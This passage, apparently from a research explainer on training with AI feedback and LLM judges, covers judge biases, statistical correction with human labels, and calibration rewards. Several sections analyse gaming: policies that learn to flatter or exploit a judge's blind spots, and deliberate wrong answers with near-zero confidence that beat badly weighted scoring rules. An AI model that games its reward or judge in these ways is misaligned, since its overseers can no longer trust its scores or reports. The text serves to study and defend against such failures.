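The small differences between AI and human feedback could easily be due to chance. For harmless dialogue, the evaluators judged each answer separately. They rated 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. AI feedback's lead was statistically significant here. The measure doesn't count helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

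Training on human and AI labels together did no better than training on human labels alone, though Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining them might. They estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, so a developer would have little reason to pay for human labels on tasks like these.

They also report that the largest PaLM 2 agreed with human raters on 78% of summary comparisons, while the raters agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. These figures don't show that the judge is better than people, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, and those are presumably easier. A judge can also exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other just by predicting the majority view. If 80% of people prefer answer A, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always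 picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

Smaller judges did worse on this test, with agreement falling to 73.8% for a middle-sized PaLM 2 and 62.7% for the smallest. Yet evaluators still preferred the model trained with the smallest judge to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also argues that, for some tasks, a state-of-the-art judge may not give much better feedback than a weak one. Prompting can also improve a judge's feedback. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters first answers the request itself, then criticises the candidate answers using its own as a reference, and then chooses one. It needed only a general principle,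 such as "best for humanity", rather than a detailed constitution.

### Does the judge teach anything new?

AI feedback may work simply because the judge is a better model than the one that wrote the training answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open models were first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then received feedback from the stronger GPT-4. Developers with access to GPT-4 could have used it to write the training answers too.

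The experiments tested this on several base models with a fixed set of requests. In the usual recipe, the models learned to copy GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then trained on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. For most models, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than ten percentage points over copying GPT-3.5's answers to all the requests. But copying GPT-4's answers to all of them, with no reinforcement learning, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged them, the feedback step added little or nothing. Using Anthropic's Claude in both roles gave similar results.

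Sharma and colleagues suggest that what a policy can already do limits how much it learns from feedback, because a judge can only choose among the answers it sees. If 100 possible answers were ranked from worst to best, a weak model's typical answer might fall around the 40th percentile and a strong model's around the 80th. If the weak model never writes anything above the 80th percentile, no amount of feedback on its answers will teach it as much as copying the strong model would.

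GPT-4 also scored the final models, with no human raters, which complicates the result. This should have favoured the models trained on GPT-4's preferences, and Sharma and colleagues were surprised that it did not. But GPT-4 may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own, which would favour the models trained to imitate it.

The smallest judge in Lee's experiments was no more capable than the model it trained, yet people still preferred the result. This seems to refute the objection, but for summaries there is another explanation. The baseline had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and evaluators preferred the summaries from models trained with feedback to those about 80% of the time. So the judge was still stronger than the Reddit users who wrote the training answers.

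The helpful-dialogue result is harder to dismiss, because the judge and the starting policy were the same copy of the same model, and training on its scores still produced answers that people preferred 66% of the time. A model can evidently give high scores to some good answers that it does not usually write, and training on those scores makes such answers more frequent. Sharma and colleagues allow for this, and limit their claim to the usual practice of replacing human raters with an AI judge. Their results are still a good reason to ask how much a model would have gained from training on the judge's own answers whenever a paper reports a large gain from AI feedback.

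A developer whose model is already the strongest available cannot copy answers from a better one, so feedback has to come from people, programs or a model of about the same ability.

### Rubrics and constitutions in current training

More recent laboratory reports describe judges that work from explicit criteria. DeepSeek's V3.2 report (2025) describes an AI judge that receives a separate rubric for each prompt in general tasks. A common way to turn a rubric into a reward is to give each criterion a weight and divide the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. For the Python function, a rubric might give 5 points for running correctly, 3 for keeping the original order and 2 for a brief explanation. A response with a correct function but a long explanation would score 8 out of 10, and one with a brief explanation but a function that runs without keeping the order would score 7.

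Breaking a judgement into parts makes each part easier to check and lets developers see what they are rewarding. But anything missing from the rubric doesn't affect the score. A rubric written in advance would probably not mention the user's 40-gigabyte file, so a function that crashes on it could still get full marks.

Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a model that judges its own answers. For requests without a checkable answer, K2 compares pairs of its answers using three sets of rubrics. One covers general values such as clarity, another contains rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and human staff write the third for particular kinds of request. Moonshot also trains K2's judging on tasks with verifiable rewards, to keep its judgments consistent with what a program can confirm.

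Rules written to stop a model from gaming an AI judge can reward another fault. One of K2's rules forbids the model from opening with praise for the user, and another forbids it from explaining why its own answer is good. Both look like responses to exploits. The report acknowledges that its criteria may favour confident answers where the facts are uncertain, because they discourage the model from qualifying what it says.

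Anthropic has moved in a different direction. The constitution it published in January 2026 is a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants, because the company came to think that a list of separate principles generalises poorly. Anthropic says that its model Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. This keeps the basic mechanism of 2022 but gives the judge more to interpret. It is harder for an outsider to check whether a ranking follows from the constitution than whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric.

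### Why consistent errors do the most damage

Newer models still show order effects. When researchers at Anthropic swapped the order of two research proposals in 2026, the probability that a model gave to one of them changed by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging the results from both orders removes this error but requires a second reading. There is no equally simple fix for a judge's preferences for certain content.

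One such preference is for longer answers. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who created the MT-Bench questions, tested for it in 2023 by padding answers that contained lists with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. People tend to prefer longer answers too. In Lee's experiments, both human and AI feedback made answers longer, although both trained models still beat the baseline after a correction for length.

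Judges may also favour their own writing. In the same 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure of the cause. Models from one developer often share training data and habits of style, so a judge can also favour other models from the same developer. This matters most when a model grades itself, as K2 does, because the judge will not penalise habits it shares with the policy.

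How much a judge's bias matters in training depends on how consistent it is. Suppose a judge compares two answers, one clearly better, and picks the wrong one 20% of the time, at random. A reward model fitted to many of these labels scores the better answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. The errors narrow the gap between good and bad answers but don't reverse their order, and more labels make the estimate more precise.

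Suppose another judge is right 95% of the time, and is wrong only when the worse answer opens with a compliment to the user. On any test of existing answers, this judge looks much better. But a reward model trained on its labels learns to score compliments higher, and more labels reinforce the error. If a compliment adds half a point to the reward and β is 0.1, the best policy under the standard objective raises the probability of an answer with a compliment, relative to an equally good answer without one, by a factor of about 150, so a fault that affected one comparison in 20 can spread to nearly every answer.

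This may be why Lee's smallest judge did so well. It disagreed with human raters on 37% of summaries, but smaller judges showed more position bias, and averaging over both orders turns much of that bias into uncertain labels. Its remaining errors may have been mostly random. But the accuracy of the labels still matters somewhat. In a separate test in the same paper, two policies differed only in how well the judge's labels agreed with people, and the one with the better labels won significantly more often.

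A developer choosing a judge should therefore look at where it disagrees with people as well as how often. Some consistent errors are easy to check for by plotting rewards against length or swapping in a judge from another family. Meta similarly treats a conflict between two reward models as a warning. Errors that nobody knows to look for are more dangerous, because a few human labels can correct a judge's average score and still miss a fault that is rare until training makes it common. A capable policy may even learn to infer what its grader rewards.

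### When human experts disagree

All these comparisons treat human verdicts as the standard, but in some fields the experts don't agree with each other enough to provide one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used the same eight-factor rubric to rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude, Grok and Llama models gave to invented mental-health messages.

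The study measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. Across the eight factors, the psychiatrists' correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. On one factor, another measure of agreement was −0.203, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer can be fatal, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

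The disagreement reflected different priorities rather than carelessness. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Suppose an answer to a suicidal user earns 5 from a psychiatrist who wants to keep the person talking and 2 from one who wanted an immediate referral to emergency services. A judge trained to predict the average would be counted as accurate if it gave the answer 3.5, a score that matches neither psychiatrist's view.

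Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger group of raters would not solve the problem. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, and a larger group would make the average more stable, but it would not settle whether a crisis answer should be directive. Somebody has to make that choice, and a developer who averages the ratings makes it without noticing. The raters also saw only isolated messages, without the history or body language that a psychiatrist normally has, so they may agree more about real patients. AI judges used in training usually lack that context too.

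Other researchers have dealt with disagreement by keeping only cases where experts agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where no program can check the answer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, barely above chance.

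Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work. Researchers outside the discussion agreed with the revised preferences held with strong confidence 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another experienced researcher would match the label 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

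The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will typically score within about five points of 50%, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and it made a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time.

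Its errors also followed a pattern. Each set of proposals answered a motivating question, which either Opus 4.6 had inferred from human researchers' proposals or the team had written. Under the rubric, neither people nor models were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same set-up, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, far worse than guessing. A consistent error like this would do damage in training, and it doesn't show up in an overall accuracy figure.

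Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong thought the test rushed both the researchers and the models. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. One reader wondered whether the models would improve if they could also debate each other. That seems a fair question, since the researchers' labels became useful only after discussion and filtering.

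Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But general ability may not be enough. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, yet both performed near chance on *TASTE*. The benchmark is too small to rank individual models reliably.

Models do much better at research when they can use experiments to correct their mistakes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time for experiments as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure different skills in different models, but they also differ in feedback. In *TasteVal*, a poor idea leads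 to a poor result, and the model can try something else. A judge that prefers the wrong proposal in *TASTE* gets no such feedback, and neither would a policy trained on its choices.

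## How can a few human labels correct an AI judge?

An AI judge that makes systematic mistakes can still produce a useful measurement if people check enough of its verdicts to find out how often it is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 outputs. The developers pick another 200 outputs at random, and both people and the judge assess them.

| | People say good | People say bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
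| Judge accepts | 133 | 24 | 157 |
| Judge rejects | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge accepted 78.5% of the labelled outputs, but only 70% were good. It is too lenient, so the true share of good outputs among the 10,000 is probably below 80%.

### Two ways to correct the average

One correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, here 133 of 140, or 95%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects, here 36 of 60, or 60%. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's overall acceptance rate p should be

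p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 72.7%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled outputs:

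θ = 0.80 − (0.785 − 0.70) = 71.5%.

The judge accepted 1.5 points more of the large set than of the labelled one, and the two formulas treat this gap differently. PPI adds the 1.5 points to the 70% that people found, which gives 71.5%. The other formula uses the fact that the judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, so each extra point of good outputs raises acceptance by only 0.55 points. A rise of 1.5 points therefore requires 2.7 more points of good outputs, which gives 72.7%.

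The 1.5 points may also be due to chance, since the acceptance rate on 200 outputs has a standard error of about 3 points. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the difference by a weight that depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. The weight here is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 71.0%.

Correction also matters when comparing models. If a new version raised the true share of good outputs from 70% to 80%, this judge's acceptance rate would rise only from 78.5% to 84%, which understates the improvement by nearly half.

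### What sets the margin of error?

The table shows 95% margins for the example, and how many human labels would give the same margin without a judge.

| Method | Estimate | Margin | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 points | 200 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 72.7% | ±7.9 points | about 130 |
| PPI | 71.5% | ±5.4 points | about 280 |
| Tuned PPI | 71.0% | ±5.0 points | about 320 |

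For PPI, the margin is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + V/m ),

where n is the 10,000 judged outputs, m is the 200 labelled ones and V is the variance of the judge's error from one output to the next. V is 0.148 here. With labels alone, the corresponding variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so PPI helps because the judge's errors vary less than the labels themselves. The 10,000 verdicts contribute only about 2% of the total variance. Judging 100,000 outputs would narrow the margin from 5.4 points to 5.3, while labelling 800 instead of 200 would narrow it to 2.8.

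The sensitivity and specificity formula has a wider margin because it divides by 0.55, which nearly doubles any error in the numerator. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, which was estimated from only 60 bad outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot set first and using it to choose how many good and bad outputs to collect. Under their rule, this example would need about 83 bad and 117 good outputs, which would narrow the margin to 7.5 points. But developers can't always arrange this split, because they don't know which outputs are good until people have labelled them.

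Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more precise in large samples than the older formula based on sensitivity and specificity whenever the judge is imperfect. In simulations with a judge that was right only 60% of the time, the older formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. For yes-or-no verdicts, tuned PPI and maximum likelihood are both as precise as any method can be. Maximum likelihood estimates the share of good outputs and the judge's error rates together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version of it that lets the judge's error rates vary between kinds of output.

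These results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of what the developers want to measure. Suppose they had chosen 100 good and 100 bad outputs to study the judge's mistakes. With the same error rates, the judge would accept 95 of the good outputs and 40 of the bad, or 67.5% overall, when 50% are good. PPI would subtract the 17.5-point difference and give an estimate of 62.5%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would still give 72.7%, because it doesn't use the share of good outputs in the labelled set. Ignoring that share discards useful information when the sample is random, but it makes the formula safer when the old labels are for outputs from a better or worse model.

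Rare behavior is harder to measure with either method. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether AI agents seek power, used the sensitivity and specificity correction on a judge that flagged 51 runs across 2,800 tasks, or about 1.8%. If such a judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs, the corrected rate is 0.9%. If it wrongly flags 2%, the formula gives a negative number, which the method would report as zero. A few dozen labels are too few to tell whether the false-alarm rate is 1% or 2%.

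### How many labels does a judge save?

Developers who have human labels could average them and ignore the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the sensitivity and specificity formula is better than averaging, given the same number of labels and unlimited AI verdicts. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the formula to be better, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are good. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the formula is better only if between 17% and 83% of outputs are good.

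None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. Whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

Tuned PPI has no such threshold in large samples, because it can give a useless judge a weight of zero. With few labels, however, the weight is uncertain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can then do worse than the human labels alone, and its software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels.

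Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes to compare Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. They kept about 41 to 49 human labels for each pairing and used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 with sensitivity and specificity. The standard formula gives a width of about 23 to 26 points for that many human labels alone, so the judges seem to have added no precision, even with tuned PPI.

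A judge was more useful in product search. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated what share of the first four search results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 searches to 30 that people had labelled cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Labelling about 18 more searches would have had the same effect, and the judgements cost $946. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku cut the error to 3.86 points for $79. Using only 3,000 AI-judged searches worked almost as well as using 60,000, so most of the spending did little to reduce the error.

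Divekar then ranked three versions of a live search system using 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgements. An A/B test confirmed the ranking, and the winner raised daily sales by about 4%. The AI judgements alone could not separate the versions, because the judge overrated all of them by similar amounts.

The savings also have a theoretical limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice. The limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

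### Judging workplace tasks

In some fields, the savings are close to zero. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared AI judges with people experienced in the relevant occupation. These people had rated AI responses to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. The study tested 33 combinations of judge model, prompt and training on 4,501 of the ratings.

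The workers accepted 61.1% of responses, while the judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama 3.3, which gave almost every response an 8). The judges were better at ranking. The best judge with near-complete results agreed with workers about which of two responses was better 65.8% of the time, counting ties as half. But a simple statistical model using only the words in the response reached 64.3% after training on 36,649 ratings.

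Correcting the scores against human ratings removed almost all of the average error, but ignoring the judge and giving every response the workers' average score does the same. The corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By comparison, the judge's verdicts in the worked example above explain about 38% of the variation in human verdicts.

That share, R², determines how much a judge can help. Tuned PPI can shrink the standard error by at most 1 − √(1 − R²), which is 21% in the example but only 4.3% for the best workplace judge. Adding about nine human labels for every 100 would give the same 4.3% reduction. When Lyu and Thompson combined judges with human labels in simulations, the typical error was the same as with the labels alone.

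Only one worker rated each response, so some of the unexplained variation must be disagreement between workers, and the 8.5% may understate how good the judges are. But this doesn't help a developer who wants to buy fewer labels, because the average of a few human ratings is uncertain partly due to that disagreement, and a judge can't remove this uncertainty if it can't predict who will disagree.

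The study also shows that developers have to correct the specific number they plan to report. GPT-OSS's average score was only 0.12 points too high, but it accepted 78.4% of responses because its scores clustered near the cutoff of 7. Across the judges, correcting the average score and then counting scores of 7 or more typically left the acceptance rate wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Correcting the probability of acceptance directly left an error of at most 0.1 percentage points.

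### Correcting each score for training

An accurate average score is enough for an evaluation, but training requires accurate scores for individual outputs. Subtracting 8.5 points from every score in the worked example would correct the average but leave training unchanged, because the same outputs would still score above average.

The labels can also turn each verdict into a probability. People approved 133 of the 157 outputs that the judge accepted and 7 of the 43 that it rejected, so an accepted output could score 0.85 and a rejected one 0.16. These scores are better calibrated than 1 and 0, and averaging them over the 10,000 outputs gives 71.0%, the same as tuned PPI. But the 24 bad outputs that the judge accepted still get the same reward as the 133 good ones.

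There is more to correct when a judge uses a finer scale. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) compared two ways to correct scores from 1 to 5, a straight line (α + β × score) and a flexible curve fitted by a small neural network. Morandi fitted each correction to either 100 or 1,500 labelled examples and tested it on 200 others.

| Correction | Labels | Average error per output | Mismatch between score distributions |
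|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Flexible curve | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Flexible curve | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

All four corrections brought the overall average within 0.08 points of the reference. The straight line stopped improving after 100 labels, while the curve continued to improve. Morandi recommends starting with a line and switching to a curve at around 1,000 labels if the remaining errors follow a pattern. A slope β below about 0.3 indicates that the judge's scores barely track human opinion and that the judge needs a better prompt rather than a correction.

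The experiment favours the curve because its "judge" was a formula with a built-in bend that no straight line can fit. The reference scores came from GPT-4, not people, and the curve's results come from a single run. The study is therefore better evidence that a straight line stops improving than of how many labels a real judge would need.

Neither correction helps much with training on preferences. A line with a positive slope never changes which of two outputs scores higher, and the curve should preserve their order too, because its only input is the judge's score. Pairs built from the corrected scores would therefore have the same winners. A correction would need information about the outputs themselves to change the order.

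Multicalibration requires a judge's confidence to match how often people agree with it, both overall and within many groups at once. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in a set of answers, and people prefer those answers 80% of the time. The judge looks well calibrated, but people may agree with it 70% of the time when it chooses the longer answer and 90% when it chooses the shorter one. Multicalibration would lower its confidence to 70% in the first group and raise it to 90% in the second.

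*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to errors linked to an answer's position, its length and whether it comes from the judge's own model family. The method, CaLLM, gives a learning algorithm the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. The algorithm searches for groups in which the judge is systematically wrong, including groups that nobody has named, and corrects the judge's verdicts in them.

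Across five datasets, CaLLM typically reduced position errors by 64%, length errors by 60% and family errors by 46%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Telling the algorithm which groups to check reduced the errors further, by about a third for length.

These gains required far more than a few labels. On the largest dataset, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, with about 59,000 of the 73,900 labelled comparisons available for learning in each round. On the smallest, with 709 comparisons, CaLLM only matched the accuracy of judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Its guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, and training can spread the errors made on them. If the people who supplied the labels favour long answers, the corrected judge will too.

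The researchers tested the judge's agreement with human preferences but did not train a policy on its corrected scores. Training would make any of these corrections less reliable, because the policy changes in response to the judge. Suppose the share of good outputs stays at 70%, but the policy learns to write bad outputs that the judge accepts 70% of the time, up from 40%. The judge's overall acceptance rate rises to 87.5%. Correcting that rate with the old sensitivity and specificity gives an estimate of 86.4% good outputs, although the true share is still 70%. To detect this error, people have to label outputs from the current policy.

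### Choosing which cases people see

Human labels are more useful when people label the cases where the judge is least reliable. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a judge decides a case only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to another judge. Developers choose the level of agreement they want, such as 90%, and the method sets the threshold so that, with high probability, people agree with at least that share of the verdicts the judge gives. People can decide the cases that no judge is confident enough to handle.

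The guarantee holds on average across the cases the judge decides, not for each type of case. If a judge is confidently wrong about answers that open with a compliment, the method may never send those answers to a person, and accurate verdicts on easy cases can hide the error. Routing by confidence therefore works best when people also check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

Developers also need to weight the labels when people check a larger share of the difficult cases. Suppose people check one in ten confident verdicts and half of the uncertain ones. Each label on a confident verdict must then count for ten outputs, and each label on an uncertain one for two. Otherwise the estimate will give the difficult cases too much weight. An ordinary 95% confidence interval also loses its guarantee if developers keep checking it to decide when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood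 Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses AI verdicts to choose which outputs people check, and its intervals stay valid even if developers stop as soon as the result looks clear.

Human labels can also show developers how far to trust a judge. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other AI models to choose a representative set of examples for people to label. It draws 20 random sets and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them across the whole collection. Compared with labelling a random set, this reduced the error in estimating the judge's agreement with people by 18.7% on average, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and the method relies on the other models disagreeing with the judge in similar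 ways to people.

Developers can also use human labels to decide how to combine several judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) argues for keeping even bad judges if developers know how often each one is right. If judges make independent errors, the best weight for a judge with accuracy a is log(a/(1 − a)). A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses its votes and makes it as useful as the first. But different language models often make the same mistakes, so ten judges may provide much less information than ten independent votes.

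## Can automated feedback teach a model to state its confidence accurately?

Human labels can correct an AI judge, but only checking a model's answers against the facts can show whether its confidence in them is accurate. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence misleads a user who would have known to look it up if the model had stated 50%.

### Measuring confidence calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are right.

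Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, averages (q − c)² over all answers, where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. Lower is better for both measures.

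Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. At 0.5, stated confidence is no better than random guessing at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

| What the model states for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
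| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

A model that always states its average accuracy gets a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. That model has the worst Brier score of the three. ECE also changes with the choice of bins. But the Brier score usually improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

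*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., July 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but Gemini's Brier score matches Opus's to three decimal places.

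### Why training produces overconfidence

A typical verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing a hard exam and points out that most benchmarks reward guessing in the same way. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it doesn't correct a model that says 99% every time.

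Preference training adds a separate bias toward stating high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even for answers that the original dataset marked as worse. Models trained with PPO or DPO also stated higher confidence than they had before preference training.

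The bias may start with human raters, but it looks small in the data. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the preference datasets behind an open reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty, though some of the hedged answers may have been rejected because they were worse.

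The reward model's bias was much larger. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between a plain statement and a hedged one corresponds to a 99.7% preference for the plain one. The researchers scored fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

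### A reward for truthful confidence

One remedy is to penalise wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from Kalai's group that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer scores −3. Cursor Tab's reward works in the same way with a threshold of 25%. But training with a single threshold only teaches a model when to answer, and doesn't teach it to state how confident it is.

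Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the stated confidence directly. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer and state a confidence q. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

R = c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

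p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability as its confidence. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, stating those probabilities gets an average reward of 0.49 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Claiming 90% for the first answer lowers its average reward to 0.45.

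Training requires only that each answer be marked right or wrong, so nobody needs to know p. Over many questions, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches how often similar answers are right.

The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an accurate 70% confidence earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. RLCR removes this incentive to answer wrongly because an answer with an accurate confidence p earns p² on average, which is never below 0.

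Log loss, the other common way to score probabilities, is less safe to combine with a correctness reward. At stated confidence q, it gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so truthful confidence again scores best. But the penalty has no limit. A wrong answer loses 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. If a right answer earns an extra point, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right scores higher on average by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence near zero. The Brier penalty can also cause this if developers give it too much weight. Tan and colleagues show that the highest safe weight is 1, which RLCR uses. At a weight of 2, deliberate errors score higher on average whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

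### How well RLCR works

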